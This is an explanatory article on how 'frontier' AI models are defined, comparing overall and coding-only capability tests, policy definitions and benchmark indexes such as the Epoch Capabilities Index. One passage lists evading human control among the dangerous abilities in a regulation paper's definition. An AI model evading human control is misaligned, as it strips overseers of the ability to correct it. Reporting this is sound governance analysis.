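# What makes an AI model "frontier": general capability or a lead in coding

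## What "frontier" means and why coding makes it disputed

A frontier model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model at or near the limit of what AI can currently do. AI companies, testers, journalists and lawmakers all use the term in roughly this sense, but they disagree about how near the limit a model has to be, and in which abilities. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, the phrase moved from research into policy in 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum and governments began using the term within months. No single definition became standard. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists the criteria in use: capability relative to the best current models, capability combined with risk, the amount of computation used in training, and mixtures of these. It also lists the view that "frontier" is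 simply hype.

The choice of definition matters a lot for a model that matches the best at writing software but trails them elsewhere, and companies released some prominent models of that kind in 2026. It doesn't affect the classification of a model that beats every rival at everything or one that is mediocre throughout.

The word "frontier" is disputed partly because it mixes breadth with level of capability. A general-purpose model is broad, meaning it can competently do many different kinds of task. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats frontier models as the most capable subset of general-purpose models, so a model can be general-purpose without being frontier. This definition clearly excludes a chess program, which is too narrow, and an old chatbot, which is broad but far behind. It is less clear whether the definition includes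 a model that does everything passably and one thing as well as any other model.

### How developers build and test models

Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, images and other data, which produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular job. Post-training then shapes the base model for particular tasks, for example by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training takes a lot of labour but only moderate computing power. The report finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models bigger.

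A company can do post-training without its own base model, because the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for anyone to download, run and train further. Another shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation mostly helps followers catch up. Bengio and colleagues note that it cannot directly advance the state of the art, because it needs a stronger model to copy from.

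Testers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In coding, the model usually works inside a harness, the software that supplies it with tools, files and instructions. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes a typical case. The main score averages five attempts at each of 100 tasks. A weighted checklist determines the mark for each attempt, and an attempt that fails any essential item gets zero. The models work through harnesses such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, so the score reflects the harness as well as the model.

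### The overall test and the single-domain test

Most of the disagreement is over which of two tests to use. Under the overall test, a model is frontier only if its capability across many domains is close to the best. Under the single-domain test, leading or tying in one important domain, such as coding, is enough.

Both rules have support in print. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, adopts a version of the overall test: a general-purpose system counts if it is at most a year behind the best on a broad suite of benchmarks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI as models at the frontier "in general-purpose or specialized domains", and the last two words let a coding specialist in. (The same passage goes on to say that such systems typically rest on a model with high-level capabilities across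 a broad range of tasks, so its drafters may not have had a pure specialist in mind.)

The rules can give very different results. Suppose two models are scored on benchmarks in three domains, each with a maximum score of 100.

| | Coding | Maths | Science | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 85 | 85 | 83.3 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 66.7 |

If "frontier" means an average within 5 points of the best, the cutoff is 78.3, and Model B falls more than 11 points short. Model B does qualify if tying for the top score in one domain is enough, because no model scores above its 80 in coding.

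Even a perfect 100 in coding would raise Model B's average to only 73.3, which is too low to count as frontier under the overall test. Changing the weights would help only if the change were drastic. If w is coding's share of the total, and maths and science split the rest equally, Model A scores 85 − 5w and Model B scores 60 + 20w, so the gap between them is 25 × (1 − w). Reducing that gap to 5 points, where Model B would count as frontier overall, requires w = 0.8. An index that is four-fifths coding is close to being a coding test.

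The single-domain test can be stricter than the overall test. A third model with scores of 78, 83 and 83 averages 81.3 and comfortably passes the overall test, but it doesn't lead or tie in any domain, so it fails the single-domain test if that test requires a strict tie. Both tests also require judgment. Someone has to decide how close is close enough for the overall test and which domains are important for the single-domain test.

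An average also hides how unevenly a model performs across tasks. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged", meaning that leading systems excel at some hard tasks but fail at simpler ones, and they conclude that these capabilities are difficult to capture with a single metric. This is a reason for caution about the overall test, but it hardly favours the single-domain test, which covers even fewer abilities. Some evaluators, such as Artificial Analysis, publish both kinds of score. Its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* gives equal weight to three benchmarks, with 322 software or technical tasks in total, and the company also runs a general index. Model B would tie for first place on a coding list like this one but rank well down a general one.

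The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model took first place in a ranking of front-end coding but fell far behind the leading American models on very hard maths, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

### Why the argument is about coding

In principle the same dispute could arise over translation or chemistry. Coding has some features that make it the likely place.

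The most basic reason is that a computer can check much of the work in coding. A tester can run a program against a set of tests to see whether it does what they require, without anyone reading the code. (It is harder to score whether the code is also clear and easy to maintain.) Legal advice and research plans can't be checked this way. Developers can also use these checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts, software marks them, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This makes coding easier to improve on purpose, so a developer that lacks the resources to lead in every area can aim to lead in coding. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, did this with Composer 2. It trained an open-weight base model further on data that was mostly code, then rewarded it for solving coding tasks in Cursor's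 own harness. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the result as "specializing entirely on coding ability".

Maths shares these features, since software can check many answers and proofs, and Bengio and colleagues name it alongside code generation as a use for this kind of training. But coding also has a very large number of paying users. OpenRouter's *State of AI* (2025) reports that programming rose from 11% of all tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in May 2025 to around 50% that November on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. That figure probably overstates coding's share of all AI use, because such a service is likely to attract software developers. Other evidence also suggests that coding is a major use of AI. Anthropic found that the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting code, with coding-agent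 activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

Coding is also hard to separate from other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analysed usage of Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development. Active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth among people outside its original audience. At OpenAI itself, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much output across Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025, though several of the researchers work for OpenAI and its staff are not typical office workers. An agent that can read files, run commands and edit documents is useful for a lot besides programming. People who favour the single-domain test can take this as a sign that coding is itself a broad ability, while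 those who favour the overall test can reply that a lawyer who hands legal work to a coding agent needs a model that is good at law.

### Frontier models, frontier labs and frontier-level abilities

Some of the disagreement is purely verbal, because people attach "frontier" to companies and to single abilities as well as to models.

A frontier lab is a company that builds frontier models. *From Leaderboards to Model Profiles* (2026), by the programming-tools company JetBrains, opens with two hypothetical models "from different frontier labs" that solve exactly the same number of coding tasks. The phrase describes the models' makers and doesn't imply that either model is itself a frontier model, because frontier labs also sell small, cheap models that nobody would place at the limit of AI, such as Anthropic's Haiku line.

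A frontier-level ability is performance near the best at one kind of task. Cursor calls Composer 2 a "frontier-level coding model", a claim that should be judged on coding results. Cursor did not initially disclose that it had built Composer 2 on a Chinese base model. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* speculates that Cursor wanted to avoid admitting that it, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, could not build its own frontier model. Both descriptions can be true, because Composer 2 can write code about as well as the leaders' models although Cursor has no model that is frontier overall and is not a frontier lab.

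Confusion starts when a writer switches from one meaning of "frontier" to another without saying so. NVIDIA's *What Are Frontier Models?* defines them as the most advanced general-purpose models and contrasts them with specialised ones, but later mentions "frontier models for autonomous driving", which are specialised in the ordinary sense. It is a marketing page, and the driving models it mentions include NVIDIA's own Alpamayo models.

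Moonshot was more careful. In a sentence quoted in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the company conceded that Kimi K3's overall performance still trailed the two strongest proprietary models and claimed "frontier-level performance across our evaluation suite". Read strictly, the claim is only that the model's results on a chosen set of tests were near the best. A hurried reader will conclude that Kimi K3 is a frontier model, but whether that is right depends on the test.

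### What hangs on the label

The label "frontier" gives buyers a rough idea of what to expect from a model on work they have not yet tried. A firm that wants only a coding agent should look at coding results and price, and has little reason to care about Model B's 60 in science. That score matters to a firm that wants one model for its engineers, analysts and lawyers, and the label will mislead that firm if the seller used it to mean a lead in coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) observed that a model near the frontier may be the more attractive purchase, even if it is not the best in the world, when it costs 40% less and customers can adapt it and run it on their own machines.

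If Model A came from an American company and Model B from a Chinese one, "China has caught up" would be true of coding but badly wrong about the average. Axios noted that in April 2026 the US government's testing centre had put the newest model from DeepSeek, another Chinese company, about eight months behind the leading American systems, and suggested that Kimi K3 may have closed that gap. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier compared the two countries on an index that combines many benchmarks. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 argued that Kimi K3's benchmark results could not settle the question alone, and that one first has to define what to measure and why. This seems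 right, especially for anyone who wants to base export controls or investment decisions on the answer.

Finally, the label can bring legal duties. California requires "large frontier developers" to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger, as Rijo explains. But the state identifies frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, not by benchmark scores, and adds a revenue test for the developer. If two companies had the same revenue but only Model B's training exceeded the computation threshold, these duties could apply to the maker of Model B and not to the maker of Model A.

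## Written definitions of a frontier model

Outside the law, the main written definitions of a frontier model come from research papers, a set of voluntary commitments and the membership rules of an industry body. They agree that a frontier model has to be broad, which rules out a pure coding specialist. They differ on how broad it has to be, which models it is compared with, how close to those models it has to come, and whether danger counts. Model B, the hypothetical model from the previous section that ties for the best in coding but trails well behind in maths and science, is harder to place because it is broad but uneven.

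### Danger as the test

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as "highly capable foundation models" that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can adapt it to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous abilities include helping a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks and evading human control.

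The definition covers models that could be dangerous as well as those that are, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and Anderljung and colleagues wanted safety rules to apply before anyone had found them. They thought no model in use at the time posed severe risks of this kind, but they advised regulators to assume the next generation might.

This definition does not require comparing a model with others. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that regulators start with models that advance the state of the art or take a very large amount of computation to train, but only as a way of finding the ones likely to be dangerous. They expected that regulators would eventually learn to identify dangerous models below the state of the art. The category can also shrink without any change in the models, because better defences in society would make some of them less dangerous.

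A narrow model doesn't count as frontier AI under this definition, even if it is dangerous. In one experiment, researchers set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would leave such systems to more targeted laws. But they add in a footnote that a foundation model does count if someone could adapt it to pose a severe risk in one narrow domain.

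Model B could qualify under that footnote despite its mediocre maths and science scores. Anderljung and colleagues point out that skill at writing and debugging code also helps with finding security flaws in software, though they add that this could end up helping defenders more than attackers. Model B would qualify because of its potential for severe harm, not its tie for first place. A model that led the world in designing web pages but was useless for hacking wouldn't qualify on the basis of that lead.

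Some of the paper's authors would have preferred to leave danger out and define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities. Under the danger-based definition, a regulator has to judge how likely a model is to be dangerous before knowing whether the rules apply to it. Model B would probably not meet the alternative definition, because it can't do anything that Model A can't. The paper acknowledges that its own definition is too imprecise for binding rules, which need a threshold that developers can check before training starts.

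### The best current models as the test

The first industry definition appeared the same month, July 2023, and did not mention danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), a joint announcement with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, defined frontier models as large-scale models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models".

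Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to meet. A new model can exceed all existing ones on the day of its release, but it then becomes an existing model and can't exceed itself. Two models also can't each be better overall than the other. Yet the Forum started with four members and admitted only organisations that develop and deploy frontier models. The companies presumably meant models that go beyond the previous generation, but they didn't write that down.

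Sixteen companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that can handle many different kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Because a model or system only has to match the most advanced models, several companies can be at the frontier at once. The signatories promised to assess severe risks and publish safety frameworks only for frontier models and systems, so the definition determines what the promises cover.

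It is unclear which capabilities a model has to match. If it has to match every capability of every leading model, there may be no frontier models. For example, if a rival to Model A scores 90 in science but only 70 in coding, Model A trails it in science and leads it in coding, so neither matches the other in everything. If matching a single capability is enough, Model B qualifies through its coding score, and the definition becomes the single-domain test. The most sensible reading is probably that a model must match the leaders' overall level, which Model B doesn't, with an average of 66.7 against 83.3.

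Under a strict reading of the Seoul text, a company whose best model is even slightly behind the leaders has promised nothing about any model it has built so far. This matters because some of the signatories were not clear leaders. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal for outside audits, gives Meta, Mistral and xAI as examples of "fast followers and open-weight model developers".

Researchers have written similar definitions with small but significant differences. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023), updated after the Seoul summit, adopts the Seoul wording and quotes three alternatives, including the danger-based definition from Anderljung and colleagues. Mary Phuong and colleagues call frontier models "the leading edge of general-purpose AI models", without specifying how close to the best model a model must be. Toby Shevlane and colleagues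 require a model to be close to or above "the average capabilities of the most capable existing models" and to differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The average of a leading group is easier to reach than the level of its best member. If the group averaged 72 across the three domains, Model B would be about 5 points below that average, compared with 17 below the best model, and its uneven scores would help it meet the requirement to differ from other models.

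### A one-year window

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* page now avoids the problem of near misses by comparing a model with older ones. For membership purposes, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, based on "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments". The Forum still describes frontier AI in general as state-of-the-art models, and says it deliberately made the membership rule wider to include more organisations that could contribute to its work.

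A company can therefore be several months behind the leaders and still qualify. The seven-month average lag that Epoch AI found for Chinese models is well inside the window, though a model 14 months behind would probably not qualify. The comparison covers only models in wide use, so a stronger model that a company hasn't released doesn't raise the standard.

*Frontier AI Auditing* has almost the same rule, with a limit of one year behind the best models on broad benchmarks. The paper measures capability because it relates more directly to risk than computing power or research spending does, although it describes those two measures as easier to administer.

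They see the inclusion of systems as the main difference from the Forum's rule. A system is a model together with the software around it, so this matters for coding, where the harness can affect the score. They also count a company as a frontier developer if it significantly extends the capabilities of someone else's frontier model, for example through further training. Cursor could be a frontier developer by that standard, but only if the Chinese base model under Composer 2 was frontier to begin with. (The audit proposal concentrates on closed models, so an open-weight model could count as frontier and still fall outside most of the plan.)

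Whether Model B passes a one-year rule depends on how fast the leaders have been improving. If the measure is the plain average and Model A is the current leader, Model B is 16.7 points behind. It passes only if the best model of a year ago averaged 66.7 or less, which means that the leaders gained at least 16.7 points over the year. With the same scores, Model B would be a frontier model if the leaders had gained 20 points but not if they had gained 10. The paper acknowledges this weakness, noting that a slowdown in general capability scores would leave very few systems in scope and that faster progress would bring in more.

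The Forum's rule is also unclear about what counts as outperforming a model on a range of benchmarks. Suppose the best year-old model scored 70 in coding, 62 in maths and 64 in science, for an average of 65.3. Model B has a higher average and is 10 points ahead in coding, but it is behind in both maths and science. It passes if the rule is applied to the average, but fails if it has to score higher on every benchmark.

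*Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that a rule based on general benchmarks can also miss dangerous models. A system might have dangerous abilities in one area, perhaps because of its training data, and still score poorly on general tests. The paper says such a system shouldn't escape audits just because it falls outside the definition. It suggests using one threshold for general capability and others for specific kinds of risk, where meeting any one of them would be enough.

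The Forum's "or" already works somewhat like this. If Model B's coding skill made it better at cyberattacks than any year-old model, it might qualify through high-risk assessments even after a slow year. (The wording leaves open whether one kind of risk is enough, or whether the model has to do well across several.)

### Applying the definitions to Model B

The table below takes Model A as the best current model and the plain average as the measure of overall level.

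| Definition | Breadth | Comparison | How close | Does danger count? | Is Model B frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Foundation model | None | "Highly capable", with no set level | Yes, it is essential | Yes, if its coding skill could enable severe cyberattacks |
| Forum's first definition (OpenAI), 2023 | Wide variety of tasks | Most advanced existing models | Must exceed them | No | No |
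| Seoul commitments (AGORA), 2024 | General-purpose | Most advanced models | Must match or exceed them | No | Probably not, unless matching one capability is enough |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | General-purpose | Models in wide use for at least 12 months | Must outperform them | It can, as an alternative to ordinary benchmarks | Probably, if the leaders gained more than 16.7 points in a year; otherwise only through high-risk assessments |
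| *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026 | General-purpose | State of the art | At most a year behind | No | Only if the leaders gained at least 16.7 points in a year |

None of these definitions clearly treats a tie in coding as sufficient. When Model B qualifies, it is usually because of the danger it poses or because the definition allows a margin of a year, which is generous. The written definitions therefore support some version of the overall test more than the single-domain test. The World Internet Conference's wording is an exception because it admits models at the frontier of specialised domains. A seller could also describe Model B as frontier by choosing the loosest reading of the Seoul text.

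*A Frugal AI Framework for India* uses a different idea of a frontier, which takes computation into account. It draws on work by Gaël Varoquaux and colleagues, who treat the state of the art as a Pareto frontier, meaning the set of models that no other model beats on performance without using more computation. A small, efficient model can be on this frontier even if larger ones outperform it. Model B would be on it if it needed less computation than Model A.

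If only the three domain scores are compared, without cost, Model B isn't on the frontier, because Model A equals it in coding and beats it in the other two domains. One more point in coding would put Model B on the frontier, since no other model would then match or beat it in all three domains. The Pareto approach is therefore very sensitive to small differences in benchmark scores, which may be within the margin of error.

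### How companies use the word

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all accepted the Seoul commitments, and with them the "match or exceed" definition. They often use "frontier" less exactly when writing about safety. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the AI-testing organisation METR, compares 12 companies' policies and quotes the passages about when a model needs stronger safeguards. In those passages, Amazon refers to "an Amazon frontier model", Google DeepMind to "frontier AI models or systems", Meta to "a frontier AI" and Microsoft to "frontier AI risk assessment". "Frontier" here seems to be mostly a name for the advanced models that the policy covers, rather than a standard that a model has to meet.

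OpenAI's wording is closer to the single-domain test. It refers to harms that could arise from "the frontier capabilities in that domain", where a domain is a kind of risk, such as cybersecurity. A model could have such a capability without being near the best at everything. Magic, a company that develops coding models, promised to design detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before deploying "frontier coding models", a phrase that implies coding has its own frontier. But Magic's policy is about dangers that might come with coding skill, such as cyberattacks and automated AI research, so it doesn't show that Magic would call a coding specialist a frontier model without qualification.

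Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what "a frontier developer" should be able to demonstrate about the safety of its systems, but does not define the term there. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies decide which developers must provide this evidence and try to spare smaller companies. The policy's recommendations depend on what a system can do, such as whether it can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical weapons, so Model B's average would not affect them.

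Product announcements use the term even more loosely, and this looseness matters more to buyers. When Cursor and Moonshot called their models "frontier-level", they compared them with the leading models, as the Seoul definition does, but Cursor did so only on coding and Moonshot only on a chosen set of tests. A customer who has the Seoul definition in mind will expect more than either company claimed.

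### The objection that "frontier" is hype

Gina Helfrich argued in a 2024 article, *The harms of terminology*, that people should reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India*, her case is that frontier AI is hypothetical and that talk of it shifts attention from the harm AI already does to speculation about existential risk.

A related complaint is that "frontier" is a marketing term. Four companies that benefit from the label wrote the Frontier Model Forum's first definition, and members' fees fund the Forum. The current membership rule is also much easier to meet than the original one, so more companies can claim the status. The Forum's explanation for this is reasonable and may well be the real one. Still, membership doesn't give a buyer independent evidence that a company's models are among the best.

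Helfrich's objection is strongest against the danger-based definition. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues conceded that existing models didn't seem to have the dangerous capabilities in question, so their frontier was largely a category of possible future models. The part of the objection that calls frontier AI hypothetical has weakened since then. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment that versions of its deep research model without safeguards were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices" create known biological threats. That charge also has little force against definitions that use benchmarks, because the scores come from existing models.

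The claim that the concept of a frontier model distracts from the risks of existing AI is harder to assess. Anderljung and colleagues also called for urgent action on those risks, so the concept doesn't require anyone to neglect them. Whether it leads people to neglect them in practice is an empirical question that a better-worded definition wouldn't settle.

The main reply to both complaints is that policy needs some term for the most advanced models. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, says that definitions in general can affect policy agendas and how enforceable laws are, and notes that the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit centered on "frontier AI models". According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, one reason to single these models out is that people understand the newest and most capable systems least. The blog post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* calls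 "frontier AI" very helpful for discussing the most advanced models at a given moment, but adds that governance shouldn't focus only on them.

This reply seems right, but it justifies using the term only when the writer has defined it. If a company claims that its model outperforms every widely used year-old model on a named set of benchmarks, anyone with access to the results can check whether this is true. A company that just calls its model "frontier" tells buyers much less, because they don't know which models the company compared it with or on what tasks.

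## How combined capability scores place a model

If a frontier model is defined as one close to the best overall, we need a way to measure overall capability. Three combined indexes are often cited in arguments about the frontier. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of test scores, using weights it chooses itself. Epoch AI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, use a statistical model to estimate a single level of ability for each AI model. All three indexes would place Model B well behind Model A, but their estimates of how far a real model trails can differ by months.

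### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs nine tests and sorts them into four categories, each worth a quarter of the total. These are the weights in version 5.0.1, which dates from November 2026:

| Category | Test | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Business projects with thousands of source files | 15% |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Workflows across several business apps | 5% |
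| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to real open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical tasks at a command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research workflows at a command line | 15% |
| Science | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Factual questions, with credit for not making things up | 15% |
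| General | HLE-Diamond | Very hard questions across many subjects | 10% |

Most of the tests produce a percentage, which Artificial Analysis multiplies by the test's weight. A model that scores 60% on FrontierCode and 50% on Terminal-Bench gets 9 + 5 = 14 of the 25 points available for coding. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, so Artificial Analysis first subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, limiting the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5, which is worth 7.5 of the test's 15 points.

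Coding officially counts for 25% of the total, but coding skill probably affects more of it than that. The science workflows take place at a command line, and in AA-Briefcase the model handles files mainly through a tool for running code. Those two tests make up another 30% of the total. A strong coder has an advantage on them, but a model that knows little science or has poor business judgment will still do badly.

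With coding weighted at 25% and maths and science splitting the rest, the hypothetical Model A would score 83.75 and Model B 65. The 18.75-point gap is slightly wider than the 16.7 points under a plain average. Coding would need the 80% share worked out earlier to narrow the gap to 5 points, with scores of 81 and 76. Its actual share of the index in 2026 has stayed far below 80%, at 25% in January, 24% in June, 20% in September and 25% again from October.

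The choice of tests can matter more than such small changes in weight. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 in early September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was second, 4 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.3, released the same month, replaced two tests that together carried 15% of the weight. Fable 5.1 and Astra were now tied at 53, and Astra was 6 points above Sol. Astra beat Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new version of Terminal-Bench, which alone accounts for almost 2 points of that lead.

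A fixed cutoff is unreliable because scores change when the index's tests do. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) defined the frontier as a score above 50 and counted six companies on it. In September, on version 4.3 of the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50. GPT-5.6 Sol had dropped from 59 to 47 and Claude Fable 5 from 60 to 50 because the tests were harder, not because either model had become less capable. Anyone using this index to define "frontier" should set the cutoff relative to the leader and name the version.

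scaling01, the commentator who asked whether Chinese models had caught up, has a more basic objection, which is that nobody should choose the weights by hand. In July, agentic tasks and coding made up 58% of the index. scaling01 also complains that it ignores how difficult each test is, and concludes that it measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. This seems a fair description, and for many buyers everyday usefulness is the better thing to measure. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a separate Progress Index that takes difficulty into account, using the same family of methods as Epoch AI and CAISI.

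### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. It is a statistical method that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together, from who answered what correctly. In its basic form, the probability that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

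where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. The probability approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and approaches zero as it falls below.

A computer searches for the model abilities and task difficulties that best account for all the results at once, so nobody has to decide in advance which tasks are hard. These estimates depend on each other, because a task is rated difficult if strong models fail it and a model is rated strong if it solves difficult tasks. There is still usually one set of values that fits best, as long as there is enough overlap in the tasks that different models attempted.

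The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three quantities that it estimates from the data, starting with the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark. The third is a slope for each benchmark, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

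where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 150, but one has a slope of 0.1 and the other 0.3. A model with a capability of 155 should score about 62% on the first and 82% on the second. The steeper benchmark is better at separating models of similar strength, so it has more influence on where they end up.

Coding therefore has no fixed share of the ECI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers misrepresent AI capability, lists the five benchmark clusters as coding, maths, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. Coding's influence depends on how many coding benchmarks Epoch AI includes, how steeply scores on them rise with ability, and whether their difficulty is close to the ability of the models being compared. A benchmark that every leading model has nearly mastered gives little evidence of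 which is best. The weights aren't picked by hand, but the index still depends on human judgment because someone has to choose the benchmarks.

Epoch AI set the index's arbitrary scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to its *FAQ*, scores are useful only for comparisons. The *FAQ* adds that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long it takes a person) that a model can complete half the time.

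*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a 10-point gain on the ECI isn't equally impressive everywhere on the scale, although in theory it should be. It compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions, which is a good reason to be careful about statements such as "progress has doubled" but matters less for deciding which of two AI models is ahead.

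*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* points out that a model's ECI can also change after its release when Epoch AI adds other models, because every value depends on all the others. Ho, one of the researchers behind the method, discloses that Google DeepMind funded the work and took part in it. There is no obvious sign that this favoured Google, whose Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 6 points behind the leaders in August 2026.

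### CAISI's aggregate

CAISI uses the basic formula, without a slope. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the method as of July, when CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks cover cybersecurity, software engineering, science and knowledge, and maths. CAISI also fits a separate scale for cybersecurity.

On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves a task 50% of the time has odds of 1. A model 200 points lower has odds of about 0.32 (1 divided by the square root of 10) and solves the task about 24% of the time. The same 200-point gap lowers the success rate less on an easy task. If the better model succeeds 90% of the time, the weaker one succeeds 74% of the time.

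Leaving out the slope matters for uneven models. If every model attempts the same tasks, a model's estimated ability depends only on how many it solved, not on which ones. The estimate is the ability at which the expected number of solved tasks equals the actual number.

Suppose the three domains have the same number of tasks and all the tasks are equally difficult. Model A solves 83.3% of the tasks overall, which is odds of 5 to 1, and Model B solves 66.7%, which is odds of 2 to 1. Model A's odds are 2.5 times Model B's, which puts it about 160 points ahead on CAISI's scale. A model that solved two-thirds of the tasks in every domain would get the same ability score as Model B. From that score, one would expect Model B to solve 67% of coding tasks, but it solves 80%.

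In a simple fit of this kind, benchmarks with more tasks also have more influence on the estimate. SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, contributes 489 tasks, while the three current maths benchmarks contribute 143 between them. CAISI doesn't describe any correction for this. Its aggregate may therefore have implicit weights that matter as much as the ones Artificial Analysis publishes but are harder to see.

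CAISI defines a frontier model as one with a higher estimated ability than any earlier model from the same country. This is useful for drawing separate trend lines for the United States and China, but it gives odd results as a general definition. On Epoch AI's scores, Qwen3.7-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, would count as a frontier model with 153.2 because no earlier Chinese model had scored as high, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 would not count with 158.3 because OpenAI had released a stronger American model the month before.

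### Measuring the gap in months

Few people have an intuition for how large a gap of 160 CAISI points or 10 ECI points is, so evaluators often convert the gap into a time lag. They usually do this by asking how long ago the leaders were at the follower's current level.

The eight-month lag that Axios cited for DeepSeek came from CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had assessed by then, and it did best in maths, software engineering and natural sciences. It was also more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American reference model, on five of seven benchmarks.

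Epoch AI's scores provide a rough check on the lag CAISI found. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, has an ECI of 149.7. GPT-5 had reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months earlier. Epoch and CAISI use different statistical models and share only some benchmarks, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the lag wasn't an artefact of CAISI's choices.

A lag of eight months can be a big difference in ability. When DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared, the best American model was GPT-5.5 Pro, 11.6 points ahead on the ECI. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the American model could handle tasks about five times as long. (That relationship dates from the launch of the index and may have changed since.)

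scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same rate. Suppose the leader is at 160 and gains 12 points a year, while the follower is at 154 and gains 8. The leader was at 154 six months ago, so the follower is six months behind. But the follower needs nine months to gain 6 points, and by then the leader will be at 169. If the follower were gaining 18 points a year instead, it would need only four months.

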